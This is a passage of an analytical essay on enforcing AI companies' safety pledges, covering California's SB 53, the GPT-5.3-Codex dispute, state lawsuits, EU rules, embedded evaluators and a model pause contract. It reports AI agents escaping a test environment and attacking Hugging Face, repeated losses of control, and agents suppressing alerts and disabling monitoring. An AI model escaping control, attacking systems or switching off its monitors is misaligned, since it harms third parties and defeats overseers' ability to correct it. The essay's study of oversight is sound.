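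The protection covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, the law's term for the most serious failures. They may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists. The protection applies to reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to reports made to journalists.

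An employee who sues must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can protect her with a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider whether other employees would otherwise be afraid to speak. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

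*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argues that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. The Assembly's analysis confirms that contractors lost protection. Employees outside safety work can still rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report a violation of SB 53. But that law mainly covers illegal conduct, so an engineer outside the safety team who reports a danger that breaks no rule may be less protected than a colleague on the team.

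### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards the framework required at that level.

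OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the company also called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. According to that report, the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

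| Whose reading | When the safeguards are required | Facts about GPT-5.3-Codex | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | High cyber capability | OpenAI treated the model as High | OpenAI broke its framework |
| OpenAI | High cyber capability together with long-range autonomy | OpenAI's tests did not show such autonomy | OpenAI followed its framework |

The attorney general could prove most of the case from OpenAI's own publications under the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI's reading would require the state to prove that the model could work independently for long periods, which OpenAI admits it has no definitive way to measure. The company relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

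OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives the critics some support. In it, OpenAI wrote that the model could make "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons". OpenAI also applied the High label without definitive evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. For autonomy, however, it treated the lack of a positive result as a reason to leave the safeguards out. If OpenAI had instead asked whether it could rule out long-range autonomy, the safeguards might have been necessary even on its own reading.

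A judge would have no obvious rule for choosing between the readings. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the state. They are also reluctant to punish people for breaking an unclear rule, which would favour OpenAI. Both principles could apply to a framework under SB 53, because the company writes it and can be penalised for breaking it. No court has decided which should prevail. Until one does, a company with a vague framework has a reasonable chance of defending whatever it did.

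Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. He objected that OpenAI had neither admitted departing from its plan nor updated it before the release. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. He said a company only has to choose a plan, communicate honestly about it and change it when necessary.

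The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny any investigation. The office had announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex by November, when it sued OpenAI over a different matter.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. California alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident depends on physical injury or enormous losses, and nobody has reported either from this attack.

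| Incident that a developer must report | How the July attack compares |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Nothing reported near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no reported injury |
| A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

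The last category gives the state its best argument, because it does not require any injury. It excludes behaviour during an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour, but the exclusion may not apply here, because OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, not their willingness to deceive the company. OpenAI could still argue that the agents broke through its controls without deceiving anyone. An earlier version of the bill might have covered the attack more clearly, since legislators limited certain categories to incidents that caused actual harm, according to the Assembly's analysis.

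An incident that a company does not have to report can still violate its safety framework. Fortune reported in July that experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". If it had not, and if the test counted as an internal deployment, OpenAI would have violated SB 53 even though nobody was hurt. OpenAI might answer that an evaluation is not a deployment, so the case would depend, as with GPT-5.3-Codex, on a phrase that the company itself wrote.

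A month after the July attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to set stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Such a law would apply to events like the July attack whether or not they injured anyone.

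Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal might also create a "moat" around established companies, because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the monitoring. He still thought the protections could be necessary. His worry is less pressing while the framework duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but it would matter if legislators extended the new duties to smaller companies.

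A duty to monitor would also need careful wording. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), evaluators including METR have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test. OpenAI reported in October that some of its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company could therefore comply with the law by having a monitoring system that a capable model could switch off.

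### California's case against OpenAI

In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident. At the end of that month, he served OpenAI with a subpoena (a legal demand for information) about cybersecurity incidents and risks more generally. In the press release, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026), he said that developers have a legal responsibility to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks during testing as well as after release.

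California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its tests were strictly controlled and constantly overseen, but missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state also says the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

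The complaint's title page cites the unfair-competition law and the law of public nuisance, but not SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 allows penalties but not an order to change how a company tests its models. Bonta wants such an order and wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53 may still be relevant because the state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and the unfair-competition law lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes.

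The two sides also dispute how much OpenAI has disclosed. The state accuses it of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, and that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. No court has tested either account. If the state is right, a framework law needs investigators who can compel answers, because a company's published documents will not show whether it followed them.

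### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely resembles SB 53. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish a safety framework and follow it. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. An earlier version would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of what they had written in their frameworks. New York dropped this rule from the final version.

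The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whatever they have promised. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes a model belongs in this group if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories must write a safety framework, set a standard in advance for acceptable risk, and go ahead with a model only if its risks meet that standard. A company that does not sign must show the European Commission by other means that it complies with the act.

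| Law | Main duty | Enforcer | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |
| EU, AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, with the code as one way to comply | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

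The European maximum fine is far larger than the American ones. OpenAI reportedly took in about $13 billion in 2025, or roughly $1.5 million an hour. California's maximum for one violation equals about 40 minutes of that revenue, and New York's maximum for a repeated violation equals about two hours. The European maximum, 3% of revenue, would be $390 million, or 11 days. To match that, California would have to prove 390 violations and win the maximum fine for each. Even if a judge fined OpenAI $1 million for each of 80 losses of control, the total would be a little over two days' revenue. The company has grown since 2025, so the fixed American fines are now an even smaller share of its revenue.

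A $1 million fine would hardly affect a company weighing the cost of a pause against the cost of being caught. In the earlier illustration, where outsiders had a 50% chance of finding out, the fine would raise the expected cost of cheating from $150 million to $150.5 million. SB 53 could have more effect by making exposure more likely, through whistleblowers and required reports, or more damaging, since customers and investors may react more strongly to a violation of law than to a broken pledge. But the company could still amend its framework, which was already its cheapest option.

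The American laws may not last in their present form. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but Congress could pass a federal law that overrides SB 53 and other state laws.

### Whether these laws reward modest promises

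If the state can fine a company for breaking its own rules, the company has a reason to write rules that are easy to keep. Under SB 53, a more careful company can face a greater risk of a penalty. For example, Alder takes a legal risk by promising outside tests before every release, while Birch takes almost none if it promises to "consider outside testing where appropriate".

Anthropic's response to the law gives this objection some support. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. It said that the RSP would remain its voluntary safety policy and could go beyond them. Two months later, it dropped its general pledge to pause, which was in this voluntary policy.

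The two documents show that a company can comply with a framework law without giving legal force to its most demanding promises. They do not prove that SB 53 made Anthropic less ambitious. The company supported the bill, and a separate document may be easier to adapt to several governments' requirements. The law also does not seem to explain why Anthropic abandoned the pledge, since Karnofsky began pressing for that change seven months before the governor signed SB 53.

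Separating the RSP from the framework it published under SB 53 may not fully protect Anthropic. The law defines a framework as documented protocols for assessing, managing and reducing catastrophic risks, which also describes the RSP. The attorney general could argue that a company cannot choose which of its safety policies counts, although Anthropic would reply that the law requires one framework and it has published one. The ban on false statements is a firmer limit because it covers anything a company says about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic could face a penalty for falsely claiming to have a safeguard described only in the RSP.

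Supporters of framework laws can also answer that legislators may set minimum contents for the frameworks. SB 53 does this weakly. A company must address the security of its model weights and the risks of internal use, but its commitments on both can be undemanding. The European code is stricter, because it requires a company to define acceptable risk and to stop if a model exceeds it. Companies still draft much of their own standard under the code, but the Commission can question whether that standard satisfies the act. It can also require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

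An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they had substantially followed their safety protocols, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Legislators removed that requirement. Illinois has since made audits the centre of its own law, SB 315.

An auditor with access to Alder's records could discover that the company had skipped a promised test, without waiting for an employee to report it. The auditor could also ask Alder what an unclear sentence meant before a release, when the answer might still go against the company. But an auditor who checks only whether a company follows its framework would have to find Birch compliant, because Birch did consider outside testing and decided against it.

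## Pledges designed to be enforced

A company can let an outsider enforce its safety pledge without waiting for a law like the one in Illinois. It can sign a contract that specifies who may act if it breaks the pledge, and how. Clothing brands have signed such contracts, but no leading AI company has announced one that lets an outsider stop it from training a model.

Such a contract needs six parts. The first is a counterparty, the person or organisation that receives the promise and may enforce it. The second is a trigger, the event that obliges the company to act. The contract must also give the counterparty access to evidence that the trigger has occurred, provide for someone other than the company to settle disputes, and set a penalty large enough to matter to the company. Finally, it must prevent the company from changing the terms alone.

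A pledge can fail if a single part is missing. Suppose Alder, an AI company, promises a laboratory to pause training if a model crosses a danger threshold, and to pay $100 million if it fails to pause. If the laboratory cannot inspect Alder's unreleased models, it may never learn that one has crossed the threshold. If Alder can amend the contract on a day's notice, it can drop the promise the day before it would have to pause.

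### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Many Western brands that bought clothes in Bangladesh already had codes of conduct for their suppliers. But workers could not enforce these codes, as with Wal-Mart's.

Within weeks, brands began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract with Bangladeshi unions and two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI Global Union. More than 200 companies eventually joined, including H&M and Inditex, which owns Zara.

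Under the Accord, independent engineers inspected well over a thousand factories, published what they found and set deadlines for repairs. Each brand had to make its suppliers take part, and had to stop buying from any that refused to carry out the repairs. It also had to agree commercial terms that made the repairs affordable, for example by lending the factory money or paying more for its clothes. Without this requirement, a brand could have demanded new fire doors while paying the factory too little to buy them.

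A union that thought a brand had broken these terms first complained to a steering committee, which had equal numbers of union and company members and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Either side could then take the dispute to arbitration, a private hearing with a final and binding result. Courts in the brand's home country could enforce that result under the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty that most countries have joined.

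The two federations brought two cases in 2016, each against a brand whose name remains confidential. They alleged that the brands had not made their suppliers finish repairs on time and had not helped make the repairs affordable. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague administered both cases, and in September 2017 the arbitrators ruled that the cases could go ahead. One brand settled that December on undisclosed terms. The other settled in January 2018 for $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at more than 150 factories.

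Because both brands settled, the arbitrators never decided how much a brand must do to make repairs affordable, the vaguest duty in the contract. The sum was also small for a global company. Still, the unions got money to fix dangerous buildings, while the workers who sued Wal-Mart over its code won nothing in court.

Walmart, Gap, Target and other mostly North American companies refused to sign the Accord. Gap objected to the legal liability it might face in American courts. In July 2013 these companies formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which also paid for inspections and published the results. They called their agreement binding, but no union was a party to it, so neither unions nor workers could take a member to arbitration over an unrepaired factory.

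By 2018 the Accord reported that its factories had completed roughly 85% of the required repairs, and the Alliance reported more than 90%. These figures do not show that the Alliance did better, because each programme counted its own repairs and their sets of factories only partly overlapped. The Alliance's members may also have worked harder because they were constantly compared with the Accord's. Still, the figures suggest that inspections, published results and the threat of lost orders, which both programmes used, achieved a good deal without arbitration.

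A pause pledge would be harder to enforce than the Accord. Engineers can calculate whether a column will bear its load, but nobody has an equally reliable test of whether a model is too dangerous to train. The unions also had members inside the factories and staff to pursue a case for more than a year. An AI company would have to find a counterparty able to sustain a case for that long.

### The Windfall Clause

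*The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 paper by Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues, proposed a contract in which AI companies would promise to give away part of any enormous future profits. The trigger would be a company's profits as a share of the world's economic output, so the promise would cost nothing unless the company became extraordinarily rich. This trigger is much easier to check than a danger threshold because the company's accounts would supply most of the evidence.

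One legal worry was that shareholders would sue the directors for giving away the company's money. O'Keefe and colleagues concluded that the promise would probably be lawful in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Delaware's courts have upheld reasonable corporate gifts, and they usually defer to directors who act in good faith and have no personal interest in a decision. Directors could also point to commercial benefits such as goodwill and easier recruitment. They would have a stronger defense if they signed early, while the expected cost was still small.

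The same reasoning would help directors who promised to pause. They would have to show that they reasonably expected the promise to benefit the company or, in a public benefit corporation, that they had weighed the public's interests against those of the shareholders.

A company could evade the Windfall Clause by earning its profits through an affiliate that hadn't signed it, just as it could evade a pause clause by having an affiliate train a dangerous model. Either contract therefore has to cover the whole corporate group. No leading AI company is known to have adopted the Windfall Clause.

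### Devices already in use

OpenAI and Anthropic have both given other people some power over their decisions, through the three devices in this table.

| Device | Who can enforce it | Who can amend it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's undertakings to Delaware and California | The two attorneys general | OpenAI, if the attorney general concerned agrees |
| Public benefit corporation status | Stockholders with a large enough holding | Stockholders, normally by majority vote on a proposal from the board |
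| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic, and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough | The trustees together with the stockholders, or a large enough supermajority of stockholders alone |

OpenAI gave its undertakings in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would continue to control. Because the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, OpenAI needed them not to oppose the change. This gave them bargaining power that most outsiders lack.

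OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee could require safeguards and halt a model's release, even when the company's own thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The company must also give notice of major changes to its governance.

These undertakings were made to attorneys general, who have real power, but no test result obliges the committee to halt a release, and its members sit on OpenAI's own nonprofit board. An attorney general could object if OpenAI ignored the committee or stripped it of its powers, but would find it much harder to object if the committee sincerely judged a dangerous model to be safe. A future attorney general might also agree to relax the terms.

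Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. Anthropic is one, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its purpose as building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. But this status does not make the directors answerable to humanity, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains.

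Under Delaware law, stockholders who want to sue a listed company for failing to balance these interests must own at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, the threshold is about 24,100 shares, which a group of worried investors could afford. They would probably still lose, because the law protects directors whose decision was informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it. A board that considered a pause and rejected it would usually qualify for that protection.

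Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust because it did not think this status was enough. The trust's five trustees have no financial interest in the company, and they elect and remove a majority of its directors through a special class of stock. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the trustees may request information from the company, although it can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' secrets.

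The trustees cannot order a pause. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They also cannot dismiss Amodei themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* If Anthropic broke a safety pledge, the trustees could replace directors and hope that the new board changed course, but that might take longer than the training run they wanted to stop.

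Nobody can sue the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust on behalf of the public. Anthropic and qualifying groups of its stockholders may enforce the trust, but a pause would reduce their profits. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority grows as the trust gains power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cited this rule as a reason to doubt that the trust could resist determined investors. Anthropic describes the rule as a failsafe for an experimental structure.

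Anthropic's stock market listing changed who those investors are. A company owned by the seven co-founders now holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so outside shareholders cannot form a majority without them. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This protects Anthropic's mission from impatient investors, but it does little to stop the founders from abandoning a pledge.

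### Evaluators inside the companies

The pledges that Amodei and Altman made on 12 September 2026, to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, mainly concern evidence. Outside testers had often examined only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it has an interest in this argument, but OpenAI's models were still experimental when they carried out the attack.

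Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a lab while doing other significant business with it. Accenture may be honest, but it has more to lose from an unwelcome finding than an evaluator with no other ties to Anthropic.

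Anthropic next chose a more independent evaluator. On 15 October it announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether its safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and will set its own priorities within agreed limits.

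OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

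These terms allow OpenAI to withhold facts but make it difficult to hide that it has done so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements and praised the choice of evaluators. He still concluded that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge, because they give evaluators access to some internal resources, depending on the project, rather than the access an employee has. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

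Neither company has announced that its evaluators can stop a training run, or that it will owe anything if it dismisses them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such evaluations might achieve little if their findings had little influence on companies' decisions. An evaluator could still resign publicly, and customers, investors or a regulator might respond.

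### The White House Accord

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent external auditor, and have a board committee review the results. The one-page accord is voluntary, and the president called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

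When the companies met officials on 3 December, they added deadlines to the Accord, agreeing to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that they also "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January.

The auditor may therefore start work a month before the company has settled the standards it should meet. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026), written in June about an earlier White House scheme, argued that accountability requires standards as well as independent evaluation. If each company writes its own standards, the auditor will have the same difficulty as one checking Birch's promise to "consider" outside testing.

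The dates make the Accord easier to check. By January, outsiders should be able to tell which of the six companies have named an auditor. But nobody can sue a company for missing a deadline, and the Accord sets no penalty. The government could press a company that fell behind, though the administration could also lose interest. The FTC could pursue a company that falsely claimed to have complied.

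### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Companies that fear falling behind would prefer to slow down together, and Anthropic has told investors that it will pace its progress only if the industry does. An agreement to slow down could break competition law even if each company could lawfully slow down alone. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so it does not apply to a company that decides by itself to release fewer models.

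Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division on 18 September 2026. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development and that this reduced the value of their subscriptions. Much of the alleged agreement took place in public six days before the suit, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each responded favourably to Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask Congress for rules or an exemption (The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

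The companies can reply that praising an essay does not amount to an agreement. Under American law, similar behavior by rivals does not by itself prove a conspiracy, so the plaintiffs will need evidence of a shared commitment. They will also have to show that a slowdown happened and that it harmed subscribers.

If there was an agreement, however, safety may be a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court answered that the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and that anyone who wants an exception should ask Congress.

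Amodei anticipated this problem in his essay and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies need not wait for an exemption before offering reassurance. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to a waiver.

The case is still at an early stage. SpaceX's AI division tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, but the judge kept it in the case (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 16 November 2026). The ruling did not decide whether there was an illegal agreement.

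Antitrust plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses, so a company could owe more for agreeing with its rivals to pause than for breaking its own promise to pause. Agreements on testing carry less risk than agreements on speed because they do not directly limit what companies sell. The Bangladesh Accord, for example, set safety standards for factories but did not limit how much clothing brands sold. An evaluator who works at several AI companies should avoid passing release dates between them. The safest way for a company to bind itself to a pause is to act independently of its rivals and sign a contract with someone who is not a competitor.

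### A model pause clause

Alder might sign the following terms with an independent laboratory:

> In return for the Laboratory assessing its models, Alder agrees that:
>
> 1. Alder and its affiliates will stop training a model within 48 hours if the Laboratory certifies that it has crossed a threshold in Schedule A and that a required safeguard is not working. They may resume when the Laboratory certifies that the safeguard works.
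> 2. The Laboratory will have the same access to models, records and staff as Alder's own safety team.
> 3. Either party may take a dispute to the Panel, which will decide within 14 days. Alder will stay paused until the Panel decides, and the decision is final.
> 4. For each day of breach, Alder will forfeit $10 million from a deposit at an independent bank to the charity in Schedule B. The Laboratory may also ask a court to order the pause.
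> 5. The Panel may lift a pause for up to 30 days at a time if Alder shows that pausing would create a specific, imminent and greater danger to life. The Panel's chair may lift it for 72 hours while the Panel meets.
> 6. An amendment needs the Laboratory's consent and 180 days' public notice. It will not apply to a model already in training.

| Part | How the clause supplies it | What to watch for |
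|---|---|---|
| Counterparty | The laboratory gives its work in exchange for the promise, which makes this a contract | The laboratory needs other income, or Alder could weaken it by cutting its fees |
| Trigger | A certificate based on Schedule A | The schedule should list named tests and scores, not phrases like "too dangerous" |
| Access | Whatever Alder's safety team can see | Alder could starve its own safety team of information |
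| Judge | A panel of three that both parties choose in advance | Choosing it during a dispute could take longer than the training run |
| Penalty | $10 million a day, and a possible court order | The money goes to a charity so that the laboratory does not profit from finding a breach |
| Limits on amendment | The laboratory's consent, and notice | The laboratory might consent too readily, so the public needs time to object |

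The penalty is the weakest part legally. American courts will enforce a sum that reasonably estimates a loss, but not one that merely punishes a breach. Alder's breach might cost the laboratory very little, so a judge could reject the $10 million. Because of the deposit, though, Alder would have to sue to get its money back. Even if Alder won, the laboratory could still ask the court to order a pause.

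If the penalty held, it would change the earlier calculation, in which a company amended its pledge for $60 million because a pause would have cost $100 million. Alder cannot amend its pledge for a model already in training. If it secretly skipped a 30-day pause and was caught, it would forfeit $300 million and lose another $300 million from the exposure. If the laboratory had a 90% chance of catching it, the expected cost would be $540 million, so Alder would pause even if doing so cost $200 million.

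A clause this strict could force Alder to cause harm in circumstances nobody foresaw. Suppose criminals use a stolen AI model to attack hospitals, and Alder's half-trained model is the best tool for finding and repairing the flaws they exploit. That same skill puts the model past the cybersecurity threshold, and one safeguard is unfinished. If Alder stops, the hospitals remain exposed for longer.

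The fifth term addresses this objection. The panel's chair could let work continue that day, and the full panel could then extend the permission. Alder would have to prove its case to someone else, whereas Anthropic would have judged for itself whether its 2023 emergency exception applied. The words "specific" and "imminent" prevent Alder from arguing that the world would be safer if it stayed ahead every time Birch catches up.

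That wording also excludes a case that worries Anthropic, in which a careful company pauses and a careless rival gradually overtakes it. A panel could not easily tell that danger from ordinary competition, so an exception wide enough to cover it would probably cover most pauses. A company that considers this the greatest risk has an honest reason not to sign, though it could still sign a pledge with a shorter maximum pause or a lower penalty.

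Other companies may refuse because they would gain too little. Brands signed the Bangladesh Accord after a disaster made their suppliers notorious, and OpenAI gave its undertakings when it needed two states not to oppose its restructuring. Alder might accept the clause if a government made it a condition of a large contract, or if an insurer would not cover the company without it.

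## What weaker statements are worth

Most AI companies would probably refuse a contract like Alder's. They are more likely to offer a target or a promise to explain their decisions. Such a statement gives nobody the power to stop a dangerous model, but it may change what a company's staff do. It may also be more useful to outsiders than a strong pledge the company will abandon once keeping it becomes expensive.

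### Four weaker forms

A public goal is a result a company says it is trying to achieve, usually by a certain date, without promising to succeed. A conditional pledge binds the company only if something happens first, such as rivals adopting similar safeguards. In a recommendation for the whole industry, a company describes what every developer should do but does not promise to do it alone. A duty to disclose and explain leaves a company free to act as it likes, provided it reports what it did and why.

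Anthropic has used all four since February 2026, when it dropped its general pledge to pause.

| Form | Anthropic's example | What Anthropic must do | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goal | Keep central records of all critical AI development work, and have AI check them, by 1 January 2027 | Report whether it succeeded | Miss, change or drop the goal |
| Conditional pledge | Match careful rivals once models are highly capable | Delay if the condition is met | Carry on if it is not |
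| Recommendation for the industry | Protect the most dangerous models from thieves backed by powerful states | Promote the idea by example and lobbying | Fall short of it |
| Duty to disclose and explain | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Describe the risks and justify going ahead | Go ahead |

The public goals are in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which covers security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. In version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic called them "not hard commitments but rather public goals". The company must maintain a Roadmap, report on its progress and set new goals when it achieves the old ones. It may change its goals, but says it will "strive to avoid" making them easier simply because it cannot achieve them. Every full-time employee can read the whole Roadmap, while the public sees a redacted version.

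In each Risk Report, Anthropic must assess the danger from its models and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also list any Roadmap goals it missed. It must keep any safeguard it described in an earlier report or disclose the change, usually in the next report. But the policy sets no level of risk at which Anthropic has to stop. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the RSP normally decide whether the assessment is good enough. Anthropic must seek an outside review only if a heavily redacted report covers highly capable models or, since April 2026, if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

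### Karnofsky's argument for achievable goals

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these looser duties may reduce risk more than the old pledge did. He starts from the difficulty of predicting what safety will require. Many people understood the old policy to mean that Anthropic would have to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers once its models were capable enough. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach that point within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such defences in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the business almost as severely as a pause would.

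Karnofsky does not think Anthropic should have accepted that pause on its own, partly because the evidence of danger would probably be unclear. In May 2025 the company applied its third-level (ASL-3) protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping people make weapons. More than nine months later, after a large effort that included a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He fears that a company that stopped work because of evidence like this would seem to be raising a false alarm.

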